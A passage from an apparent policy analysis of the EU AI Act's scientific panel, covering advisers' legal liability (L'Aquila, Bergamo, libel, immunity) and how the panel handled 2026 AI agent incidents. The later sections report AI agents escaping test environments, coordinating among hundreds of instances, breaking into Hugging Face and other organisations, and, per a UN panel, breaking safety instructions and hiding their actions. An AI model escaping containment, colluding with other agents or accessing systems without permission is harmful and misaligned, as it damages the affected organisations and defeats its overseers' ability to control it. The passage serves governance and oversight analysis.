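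The appeal judges assessed what each of the seven men had said instead of treating them as a group. They found the scientific opinions correct by the standards of the time. They also held that the Civil Protection Department had the duty to inform the public. The experts' invitation had not mentioned public communication, and they believed they were advising officials. One of the six experts gave television interviews after the meeting, but he said only that nobody could predict earthquakes, and no witness cited his words as a reason for staying at home. De Bernardinis, by contrast, had made scientific claims outside his expertise before hearing from the experts.

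To convict him, the judges had to find that his words caused the victims to decide to stay indoors, and that this decision led to their deaths. The defence argued that the victims had chosen freely. The courts replied that a statement can cause another person's free decision if it supplies the reason for it.

At the trial, Billi relied on an anthropologist's theory about how official information shapes group behaviour. The appeal judges rejected it because nobody had tested it properly or measured its error rate. They started instead from the common experience that people tend to trust officials who appear to have science behind them. For each victim, they then examined evidence of whether the person had usually gone outside after a shock, whether they had heard De Bernardinis and changed their mind because of what he said, and whether they would otherwise still have been outside at 3:32.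 The court convicted De Bernardinis over 13 deaths and cleared him over 16 others, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*.

The final ruling, which INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court* summarises, upheld these results. Cavallo (2016), in *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello*, quotes the passage most useful to advisers, in which the judges wrote that scientific inquiry must be completely free and that a scientist's responsibility to society begins when the work becomes public. The Italian state remained liable for damages alongside De Bernardinis because it had failed to supervise him. Guido Bertolaso, the department's head, had spoken in a phone call of the need to "reassure people". A court acquitted him in September 2016 (AGI, 2016).

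It seems fair to treat the experts' advice and the official's interview differently, but the result also left one man criminally responsible for a failure that involved several people and offices. Domenico Notaro, a legal scholar who contributed to a round table on the ruling (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017, in *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico*), argued that criminal law deals badly with such collective failures. He welcomed the court's view that officials do not always have to plan for the most destructive event imaginable. In 2010 the same court had come close to requiring that in a landslide case, and under such a rule advisers would be safest warning about everything.

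The six experts were acquitted, but only after about five years of legal proceedings, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). International scientific bodies feared that the prospect of such a case would deter other scientists from advising governments.

### The COVID-19 advisers in Bergamo

The L'Aquila ruling helped a later group of Italian advisers. In February 2023, prosecutors in the province of Bergamo, one of the places in Europe that COVID-19 hit hardest in early 2020, accused nine members of the government's scientific committee of negligently helping to cause an epidemic and 57 deaths. At meetings between 26 February and 1 March 2020, the committee had not recommended sealing off the towns of Alzano Lombardo and Nembro. The prosecutors relied on an estimate that sealing them off from 27 February would have prevented 4,148 deaths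 in the province.

On 24 July 2023 the Tribunale di Brescia (2023) dismissed these charges. The judges called the committee's role purely advisory. The government did not have to consult it, and had not done so before sealing off the area around Codogno, where doctors found the first local case. Citing the final L'Aquila ruling, the judges held that negligence requires a rule that specifies how to prevent the harm. The rules that created the committee gave it tasks but no such instructions.

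The prosecutors also could not show that the committee had caused the deaths. Their statistical estimate could not identify anyone whom an earlier closure would have saved. The judges found that one of the 57 listed victims had been included by mistake and was alive in May 2020, when they gave investigators a statement. Another had died on 22 February, before the first of the meetings, and ten more had symptoms by 25 February. Nobody had established how any of the victims caught the virus.

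The Corte di cassazione (2025) has since rejected another of the judges' reasons, that a person could not commit the crime of negligent epidemic by failing to act. L'Indipendente's *No, la Cassazione non ha deciso che chi rifiuta i tamponi è* (2025) explains that the case concerned a workplace outbreak after a failure to provide protective equipment and training, and that an omission counts only if there was a legal duty to protect others. Advisers in a similar case could still rely on their advisory role and the lack of proof that they caused particular deaths.

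In June 2023 the same court had cleared Giuseppe Conte, the former prime minister, and Roberto Speranza, the former health minister. According to The Local's *Italy's ex-PM and health minister cleared in Covid investigation* (2023), the judges noted that Speranza had adopted the measures his experts proposed. Following expert advice is a reasonable defence for a minister, but it gives victims' families a reason to question the experts' role next.

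The Brescia judges returned to prosecutors a separate charge that five people had refused to carry out official duties. Another part of the inquiry, into the failure to update Italy's 2006 pandemic plan, moved to Rome. It ended on 12 May 2026, when a judge found that the time limit for prosecution had passed, according to Secolo d'Italia's *Covid, l'ultima beffa* (2026). The defendants were two health ministry officials and Ranieri Guerra, a former senior WHO official who had earlier worked at the ministry.

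Neither Italian case closely resembles the EU panel's position. Most of the nine committee members in the Bergamo case were senior officials or heads of public institutes and held their seats because of those jobs, whereas the EU panel's members are outsiders who serve in a personal capacity.

### Blame for a danger the panel missed

Suppose the panel votes down an alert about Tern, a hypothetical model, and criminals then use it to shut down a hospital. Any prosecution of the panel's members would fall under national criminal law, which differs between countries, and an Italian ruling would not bind a court in Poland or Ireland.

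A conviction would still be unlikely. To convict someone for failing to act, prosecutors normally have to show that the person had a duty to act, but Article 90 of the AI Act says only that the panel "may" send an alert. Prosecutors would also have to prove that an alert would have led the AI Office to act, that the company would have fixed the problem in time, and that the criminals would not have used another model. The causal chain in L'Aquila was much shorter. A member who had gone on television to tell hospitals that Tern was safe would be at greater risk of conviction.

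### When a company sues over a warning

Companies have already sued individual scientists over safety warnings. Henrik Thomsen, a Danish radiologist, spoke at a conference in Oxford in 2007 about kidney patients who had developed a serious disease after scans with the contrast agent Omniscan. Its maker, GE Healthcare, sued him for libel in London, and the two sides settled in 2010.

In 2001 Tarmo Lehtinen, an engineer at a Finnish ministry, said on television that an Italian company's vehicle lifts could be dangerous. The company, AGM-COS.MET, sued Finland and Lehtinen personally. In 2007 the EU's Court of Justice held that a state is responsible for an official's statement if the audience could reasonably take it as the state's own position. EU law neither required nor prevented making the official pay as well, so that depended on national law.

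Both men had spoken in public. A lawsuit over a confidential alert from an official panel remains hypothetical and would be harder for a company to win. The company would first have to learn what the alert contained, and many legal systems protect honest reports to a public authority. In 2004, an EU court also rejected a French apple exporter's claim against the Commission over a food-safety alert about pesticide residues.

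Since May 2026, EU countries have had to give people who speak on matters of public interest some protection against abusive lawsuits. In cross-border civil cases, a court must be able to dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early and make the claimant pay the costs. If a company from outside the EU brings an abusive case in its own country against an EU resident, the resident can seek compensation at home. This should help panel members, since most of the companies they will write about are American. But these rules do not stop a company with a plausible claim from going to trial, and the legal fees could ruin even an academic who wins.

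### Secrets and undeclared interests

The duty of confidentiality creates a clearer risk, because a member can breach it with one careless email. Dismissal is the only penalty in the European Commission's implementing regulation, but a company could also sue the member under national law for revealing a trade secret. In some countries, including Germany, revealing a trade secret for gain or to harm its owner can be a crime. The duty of secrecy in the EU treaties continues after a member's term ends.

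No member of the panel is known to have faced such a claim, but an informant in an early EU competition case was convicted of economic espionage. In 1973 Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission documents about the company's illegal dealings in vitamins. The Commission carelessly let the company work out who he was, and Swiss police arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half of his losses. An employee who gives a panel member evidence could face a similar danger, so a member's carelessness might harm the source more than the member.

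A US criminal statute bars FDA advisers from taking part in matters that affect their own finances. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful breach. Prosecutions of scientists under this law are rare. The best-known defendant, Trey Sunderland, was a full-time researcher at the National Institutes of Health, not an outside adviser. He pleaded guilty in 2006 over payments from Pfizer and received two years' probation.

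The EU has no general equivalent for panel members, but national law may apply. French prosecutors put several doctors on trial for illegal conflicts of interest because they had worked for or advised the country's medicines agency while taking money from Servier, the maker of the diabetes drug Mediator. An EU panel member who hid that an AI company had paid them could therefore be prosecuted as well as dismissed.

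### Who protects the advisers

| | FDA committee member | WHO committee expert | EU panel member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil claim over official work | The US government normally replaces the adviser as defendant | Immune, in countries that accept the WHO's rules | No protection in the panel's regulation |
| Prosecution over official work | No general immunity | Immune, in the same countries | No protection in the panel's regulation |
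| Can the protection end? | Yes, if a court finds that the act was outside the adviser's official role | Yes, if the Director-General waives it | Does not apply |

Because FDA advisers usually count as special government employees, the government can take over as defendant if someone sues one of them for negligence in their official work. But the law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes claims for libel and for interference with contracts. A drug company that blamed an adviser's mistaken remark for its losses would therefore probably be unable to sue anyone successfully.

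WHO experts have stronger protection under a 1947 treaty on the UN's specialised agencies. They are immune from legal process for what they say, write or do in their official work, even after that work ends. The Director-General must waive the immunity if it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the WHO's interests.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) considered almost identical wording for UN experts in 1999. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer and the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges, told a magazine that some companies seemed to have improper influence over Malaysian courts. Companies and individuals sued him for more than $100 million in total. The ICJ held that he was immune because he had spoken in his UN role. His immunity covered a press interview, the same kind of statement that was the main basis for convicting De Bernardinis.

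The EU panel's members have much weaker legal protection. The implementing regulation contains nothing on liability, immunity or indemnity (a promise to pay someone's legal costs and damages). A protocol to the EU treaties makes officials and other EU staff immune from legal proceedings over their official words and acts, but panel members are not staff. An unpaid scientist working on an alert would therefore probably lack the immunity that an AI Office official working on the same alert would have.

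The same protocol gives "members of the advisory bodies of the Union" the customary immunities while they carry out their duties. The phrase more naturally refers to the two advisory bodies that the treaties themselves established, the Economic and Social Committee and the Committee of the Regions. Panel members could argue that it also includes them, but a scientist would be unwise to rely on this wider reading before a court has accepted it.

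Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Union to pay for damage that its institutions or "its servants in the performance of their duties" cause unlawfully. It is unclear whether panel members count as servants, but a company could base its claim on the Commission's own handling of an alert. The company would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the two. An honest alert that proved mistaken would rarely meet that test, but a leak might. In 2008 an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €56,000 to two former senior officials, partly because information about a fraud inquiry had reached the press.

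Article 340 lets a company sue a defendant with plenty of money, which makes the company less likely to sue an individual scientist. Unlike the US rule, Article 340 does not clearly prevent the company from suing the scientist as well.

A member's letter of appointment, or the contract for a paid task, could provide more protection. Members who start an alert themselves may have no such contract. Their universities' insurance might not cover them either, because they serve on the panel in a personal capacity, not as university employees.

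### Harassment, visa bans and pressure from colleagues

Scientists may be more likely to face threats than lawsuits. In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, and 15% said they had received death threats. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to reply, so the true share could be lower. In May 2021, Marc Van Ranst, a virologist who advised the Belgian government, went into hiding with his family after a heavily armed soldier who had threatened him went missing.

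The EU must help its officials when someone threatens or defames them because of their work, but this duty comes from its staff rules, which do not cover panel members. The Commission publishes members' names and CVs, so it ought to offer them at least a security contact and legal advice.

Governments can also pressure advisers. On 23 December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, whom it accused of trying to make American platforms censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The others led organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, was living in the United States, and a judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him.

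Two of the five ran HateAid, a German group with an official role under the Digital Services Act in reporting illegal content to platforms. The panel's role is similar in that both involve sending formal warnings about mostly American companies under EU law. None of the five was targeted for assessing AI models, and a visa ban on a panel member over an AI alert remains hypothetical. But such a ban could seriously harm a researcher who works with American laboratories, and immunity in European courts would not protect against it.

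Pressure can also come from an adviser's own organisation. In 2020 the WHO's office in Venice published a report that called Italy's initial response to COVID-19 improvised and chaotic. The WHO withdrew it after about a day. Francesco Zambon, who coordinated the report, complained of pressure to change it, according to Secolo d'Italia.

### Reducing the risk without removing responsibility

Separating scientific advice from public communication would reduce members' legal risk the most. The AI Office should answer questions about whether a model is safe to use, and members should not offer reassurance on its behalf. But members' silence can mislead the public if an official misstates what they think. In L'Aquila, the experts issued no formal statement that residents could have compared with De Bernardinis's interview. That is another reason for the panel itself to approve the public summary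 of an alert, and the chair should be free to correct officials who misstate it.

The wording of that summary could matter in court. Members can prove a statement such as "Tern took over 14 of 40 simulated networks, and nobody has tested it against trained defenders", but no test can support a promise that "Tern is safe". They should avoid calling a company reckless or dishonest unless they have evidence of what its managers knew.

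A short written explanation of each vote would also help panel members in court, if it was dated and named the evidence behind the vote. The L'Aquila appeal judges acquitted the six experts partly because they examined each expert's statements separately. Written explanations can also help a prosecutor, so members may be tempted to write as little as possible. But an honest explanation written at the time is usually a better defence than what a member remembers several years later.

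The Commission could remove much of the remaining financial risk by promising in writing to pay members' legal costs and any damages arising from work they did in good faith. The promise should exclude deliberate leaks, bribes and hidden interests. It would probably cost little, because successful claims should be rare, and it would especially help members who start alerts without being paid. The promise could not stop a criminal prosecution, since immunity from national courts would need a firmer basis in EU law.

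Full immunity on the WHO's model would go too far for a panel whose members can see companies' secrets, unless the Commission had to waive it for serious misconduct. Protecting honest scientific judgement, even when it is wrong, is easier to justify. But people who have lost relatives may see any such protection as a way to avoid explaining what happened. EU Reporter's *Italian court drops COVID case against Lombardy president and others* recorded a victims' association's complaint after the Bergamo dismissal that "no one will have to answer to the families".

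Aviation has a better way to give such families an explanation. When an aircraft crashes in the EU, independent investigators establish the causes and publish a report, aiming to prevent another accident rather than assign blame. After a serious AI accident, a similar body could examine the panel's votes and notes and publish what the members had known. Prosecutors would deal with anyone who had lied, taken a bribe or hidden an interest.

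## The 2026 AI agent incidents as a test of the EU panel

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools and work with little supervision) escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The Next Web, a technology news site, called it the first documented case of an agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

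Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

The first of these disclosures came less than two months after the EU panel was appointed, and just before the Commission could enforce its rules on AI models. Loss of control is one of the dangers the panel is meant to watch for, so the incidents are the best test so far of what the panel can contribute.

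### What the Commission and the panel did

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents on 31 July, two days before its powers began, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters). It sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies in late August. It did not name the recipients, and it left out some providers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

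The panel held its special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told members that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one topic was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

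Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

The panel met again on 23 November. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) was more cautious, saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

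The European Commission credits the panel with one specific contribution. Since the October meeting, it has contributed questions to the requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. It is not entirely clear which requests these were. If they were the ones Euronews reported on 14 October, members had at most five days to write their questions. They may instead have contributed to a later round, since Uuk said in late November that the Commission was asking the two companies for additional information.

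Members also warned the Commission informally at the October meeting. They told Virkkunen that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that more capable models tended to drift further from their design objectives. They were also concerned that many incidents might go unreported. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises these remarks from Euronews. A spoken warning doesn't need 31 votes, but the AI Office doesn't have to act on it.

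Nobody had reported a qualified alert by 6 December 2026, and the Commission's account of the November meeting does not mention one. The panel may still have issued one, because it is unclear whether the Commission must publish alerts. The spokesperson's statement is also consistent with an alert, because a request for information is one of the measures that can follow one.

### Whether the incidents would have justified an alert

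The panel can issue an alert only if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or that it belongs in the systemic-risk class. An alert on the second ground would have given the AI Office no new information here, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code of practice, including its safety commitments for models in that class.

The first ground is more promising, and the case is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

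| What the drafters would need | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| A particular model | Two OpenAI models, one of them its flagship | A recent Claude model |
| An identifiable harm | Agents broke into a company's live systems | A model entered three organisations' systems without permission |
| A risk at EU level | The incident affected customers in the EU | Unclear, because the Commission was still asking whether any victim was based in the EU |
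| A reason to expect it again | Hundreds of agents took part, and OpenAI's models had escaped a test before | Two other companies reported similar incidents |

An actual break-in is much better evidence than a laboratory test, but it is hard to show that the risk comes from the model. If the break-in happened only because OpenAI built a weak test environment, OpenAI could fix the environment and say the danger was gone. An alert about the model would then address the wrong problem.

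In September, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If that is right, the danger exists wherever customers use the model. For example, a company that lets an agent manage its servers could be at risk even if OpenAI's test environments were perfect.

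To issue an alert, the panel would therefore have needed evidence about the models that European customers could buy. It could have got some of this with ordinary accounts, by giving the models long tasks in a simulated network and seeing whether they ignored clear limits. A few clear violations would have strongly supported an alert, though good behaviour would have proved little. OpenAI's records of its agents' behaviour would have been more informative, but the panel could have got those only through the AI Office.

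### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

An alert has to concern a general-purpose model, and the Act's definition excludes models still in research and development. According to Euronews, the companies had not released the models in the EU when the incidents happened. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to developing and testing a model. He thought it was a stretch to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

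The Commission told Tech Policy Press that providers' duties to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". An official who spoke anonymously to Euronews described a narrower position. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

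The comparison shows why a regulator would want the power, but not that the Act grants it. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as placing a product on the market. An agent that breaks into a company has affected the market, but nobody has supplied it to a customer. Scannell therefore seems right about models that a company has never sold and does not intend to sell.

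His argument is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closely related models in Europe and must assess those models' risks. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could also rely on the code of practice, which both companies have signed. According to Soares, they promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards if the risks become unacceptable.

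The exemption would also matter less if one of the models had already been on sale. This may have been the case, since The Next Web described one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. The AI Office can find out by asking OpenAI when it first offered each model to European customers.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), panel member Herbosch and his co-author Hannes Bastians argue that companies had to report an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but might not have to report future ones. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. If they are right, a company could lose control of a model in a way that worried every member of the panel and have no legal duty to tell EU regulators.

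The panel's confidentiality rules allow Maarten Herbosch to write such an article. The article would be a poor basis for OpenAI to object if he later drafted an alert about the company. OpenAI might say he had already decided that it had a duty to report, but an opinion about what the law requires is quite different from a financial tie, and his article also gives companies an argument for not reporting the next incident.

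The panel could still issue an alert despite the dispute. The alert could name the related model that is on sale, describe the escape as evidence about that model, and leave the AI Office to decide how far its powers extend. This wouldn't help when no related model is on sale, which may be the more dangerous case if a company keeps its strongest system for its own research.

### What an alert would have added

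The AI Office had learned of the Hugging Face incident from OpenAI and could ask for information without an alert from the panel. Its requests in August suggest it was willing to do so.

An alert might have made the office act sooner. If the panel had sent a complete one on 3 August, the day after the Commission's powers began, the office would have had until 17 August to launch a measure or close the alert. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic got formal questions about the incidents in October, six to eight weeks after that deadline. The office used some of the time to study information the companies gave it voluntarily, which turned out not to be enough.

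The panel was very unlikely to manage this. It was two months old, and it would have needed 31 votes at the start of August on an incident that experts were still trying to understand. METR's investigation came out later that month. The office could also have met the deadline with a short list of questions and still sent the important ones in October.

An alert would also have strengthened the case for a full evaluation. Article 92 singles out alerts as a reason for one, so a company would find it harder to call the evaluation unnecessary. The panel could still send an alert, and the stronger case may matter if the companies' answers are unsatisfactory.

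The formula for deciding how likely a danger must be before the panel sends an alert gives a rough idea of how much the regulator's own activity matters. In the earlier invented example, an alert gave a one-in-ten chance of preventing €1 billion of damage. It was worth sending if the probability of real danger was above 10%, once the formula allowed for the panel's credibility. Now suppose the AI Office is already investigating, so that an alert improves the chance of preventing the damage by only one percentage point. The alert then prevents €10 million of damage on average, or €9 million after subtracting its €1 million burden. With the cost of a false alarm still at €11 million, the threshold becomes:

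11 / (11 + 9) = 55%

So members who thought a danger had a 40% chance of being real could reasonably stay silent because the office was already dealing with it, but they should send an alert without hesitation if the office knew nothing about it.

In at least one 2026 incident, a panel alert could have been the AI Office's first news of the problem. OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes Ruby software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report that the Act required. If an employee or an outside tester had told a panel member in May or June, the panel could have alerted the AI Office weeks before the Hugging Face incident. However, the panel might not have been ready, because the Commission appointed its members only on 1 June.

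Google's incident is a less clear example. Google disclosed it publicly, but the Commission named only OpenAI and Anthropic when it described its questions about loss of control. The AI Office may have questioned Google without announcing it. An alert about Gemini would have forced the office to decide whether the incident deserved a formal response, and panel members could have drafted the alert largely from what Google had published.

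An alert would matter most if the Commission did not want to act. In October it had every reason to look active, because Virkkunen had said that Europe was well equipped to deal with such models and a Commission spokesperson had said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce its safeguards. Trade pressure could quickly change that. According to The Next Web, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. If officials wanted to postpone a case against an American AI company during trade talks, they would have to respond to an alert with a formal decision. They could still close the matter without publishing a reason, so an alert would make delay uncomfortable without preventing it.

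### The UN panel's report on the same incident

The UN panel published its assessment of the Hugging Face incident on 21 September, about two and a half weeks before the EU panel's special meeting. The assessment was the UN panel's first thematic brief, published as world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly.

The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long warned that three conditions could together lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not show that people could reliably control such agents, especially more capable ones. The panel did not predict a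 severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety.

This is more than the EU panel has published about the incident. The UN panel could respond quickly because it was writing about a public event and did not have to accuse a provider under a particular law. It could also discuss the whole industry, while an EU alert has to identify a model and a concrete risk. The UN panel thinks the main problem for governments is shifting from AI models to AI agents, whose behaviour also depends on their tools and surroundings, a finding that would be awkward to fit into an EU alert.

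The disadvantage is that nobody has to answer the UN panel. Governments can read its brief and do nothing. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio also took the argument to the Security Council, where he called for licensing the most advanced AI. A licensing system would need new laws in the countries where the companies work. The EU panel can make a much smaller demand, that one office examine one model, but that office must respond within two weeks and has legal powers over the company.

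The two panels could be more useful together. An EU rapporteur could attach the UN brief to an alert as evidence of how an agent might break its instructions, then add the model-specific facts that Article 90 requires. The AI Office would have to judge the brief on its evidence, since the UN panel has faced criticism over its donors' ties to AI companies. Bengio sits on both panels and could explain the brief to his EU colleagues, but someone else should probably draft the alert. His public statements about the incident would make it easy for OpenAI to object, even though they show no financial interest in the outcome.

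### How many staff could follow up an alert

An alert requires the AI Office to respond but doesn't give it more staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Before then, Virkkunen had been asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. The answer was that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The two figures probably include many of the same people, so they shouldn't be added together.

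The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission, and Anthropic offered the agency access to its Mythos model. The EU had asked for access for months before Anthropic agreed in June, according to The Next Web. Since August the Commission has been able to fine a company that blocks an evaluation, which should shorten such delays.

The unit could handle only a few serious cases at once. Suppose each formal investigation needs six evaluators for six months, which is a guess. Investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic would then take 12 of the 36 staff. If panel alerts about two other models led to investigations of the same size, those would take another 12. The remaining 12 would have to read every other company's safety reports, follow up serious incidents and answer questions from national authorities. If each investigation needed twelve evaluators instead, the four would require 48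 people, more than the whole unit.

The panel should therefore choose its alerts with some care. If two members are each right that a different model is dangerous, they might still do more good by putting the more urgent case first. A weak alert during the OpenAI investigation could take an evaluator away from reading the records of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Critics have made the shortage a political issue. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted criticism within Europe of the pace and resources of enforcement. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office has sufficient legal powers but needs the political backing, money and expertise to use them. In November campaigners and researchers asked EU leaders to fund a way to verify what companies declare about their models, noting that the most demanding duties depend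 on these declarations. The unreported escape in May supports their point, because even a larger staff of evaluators cannot examine an incident they do not know about.

Slow work also makes it easy for companies to deflect an investigation. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut down the model and replaced it. If an investigation takes six months, either claim may well be true by the end. An alert would stay useful for longer if it described behaviour that the replacement might share and proposed a test for it, so that the office could run the same test on the new model.

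Panel members could make up some of the staff shortage, since the Commission can appoint and pay them to evaluate a model. But most have other jobs, and some of those best qualified to study escaped agents work for organisations that now have teams inside OpenAI or Anthropic, so the Commission may have to do without them in these two investigations.
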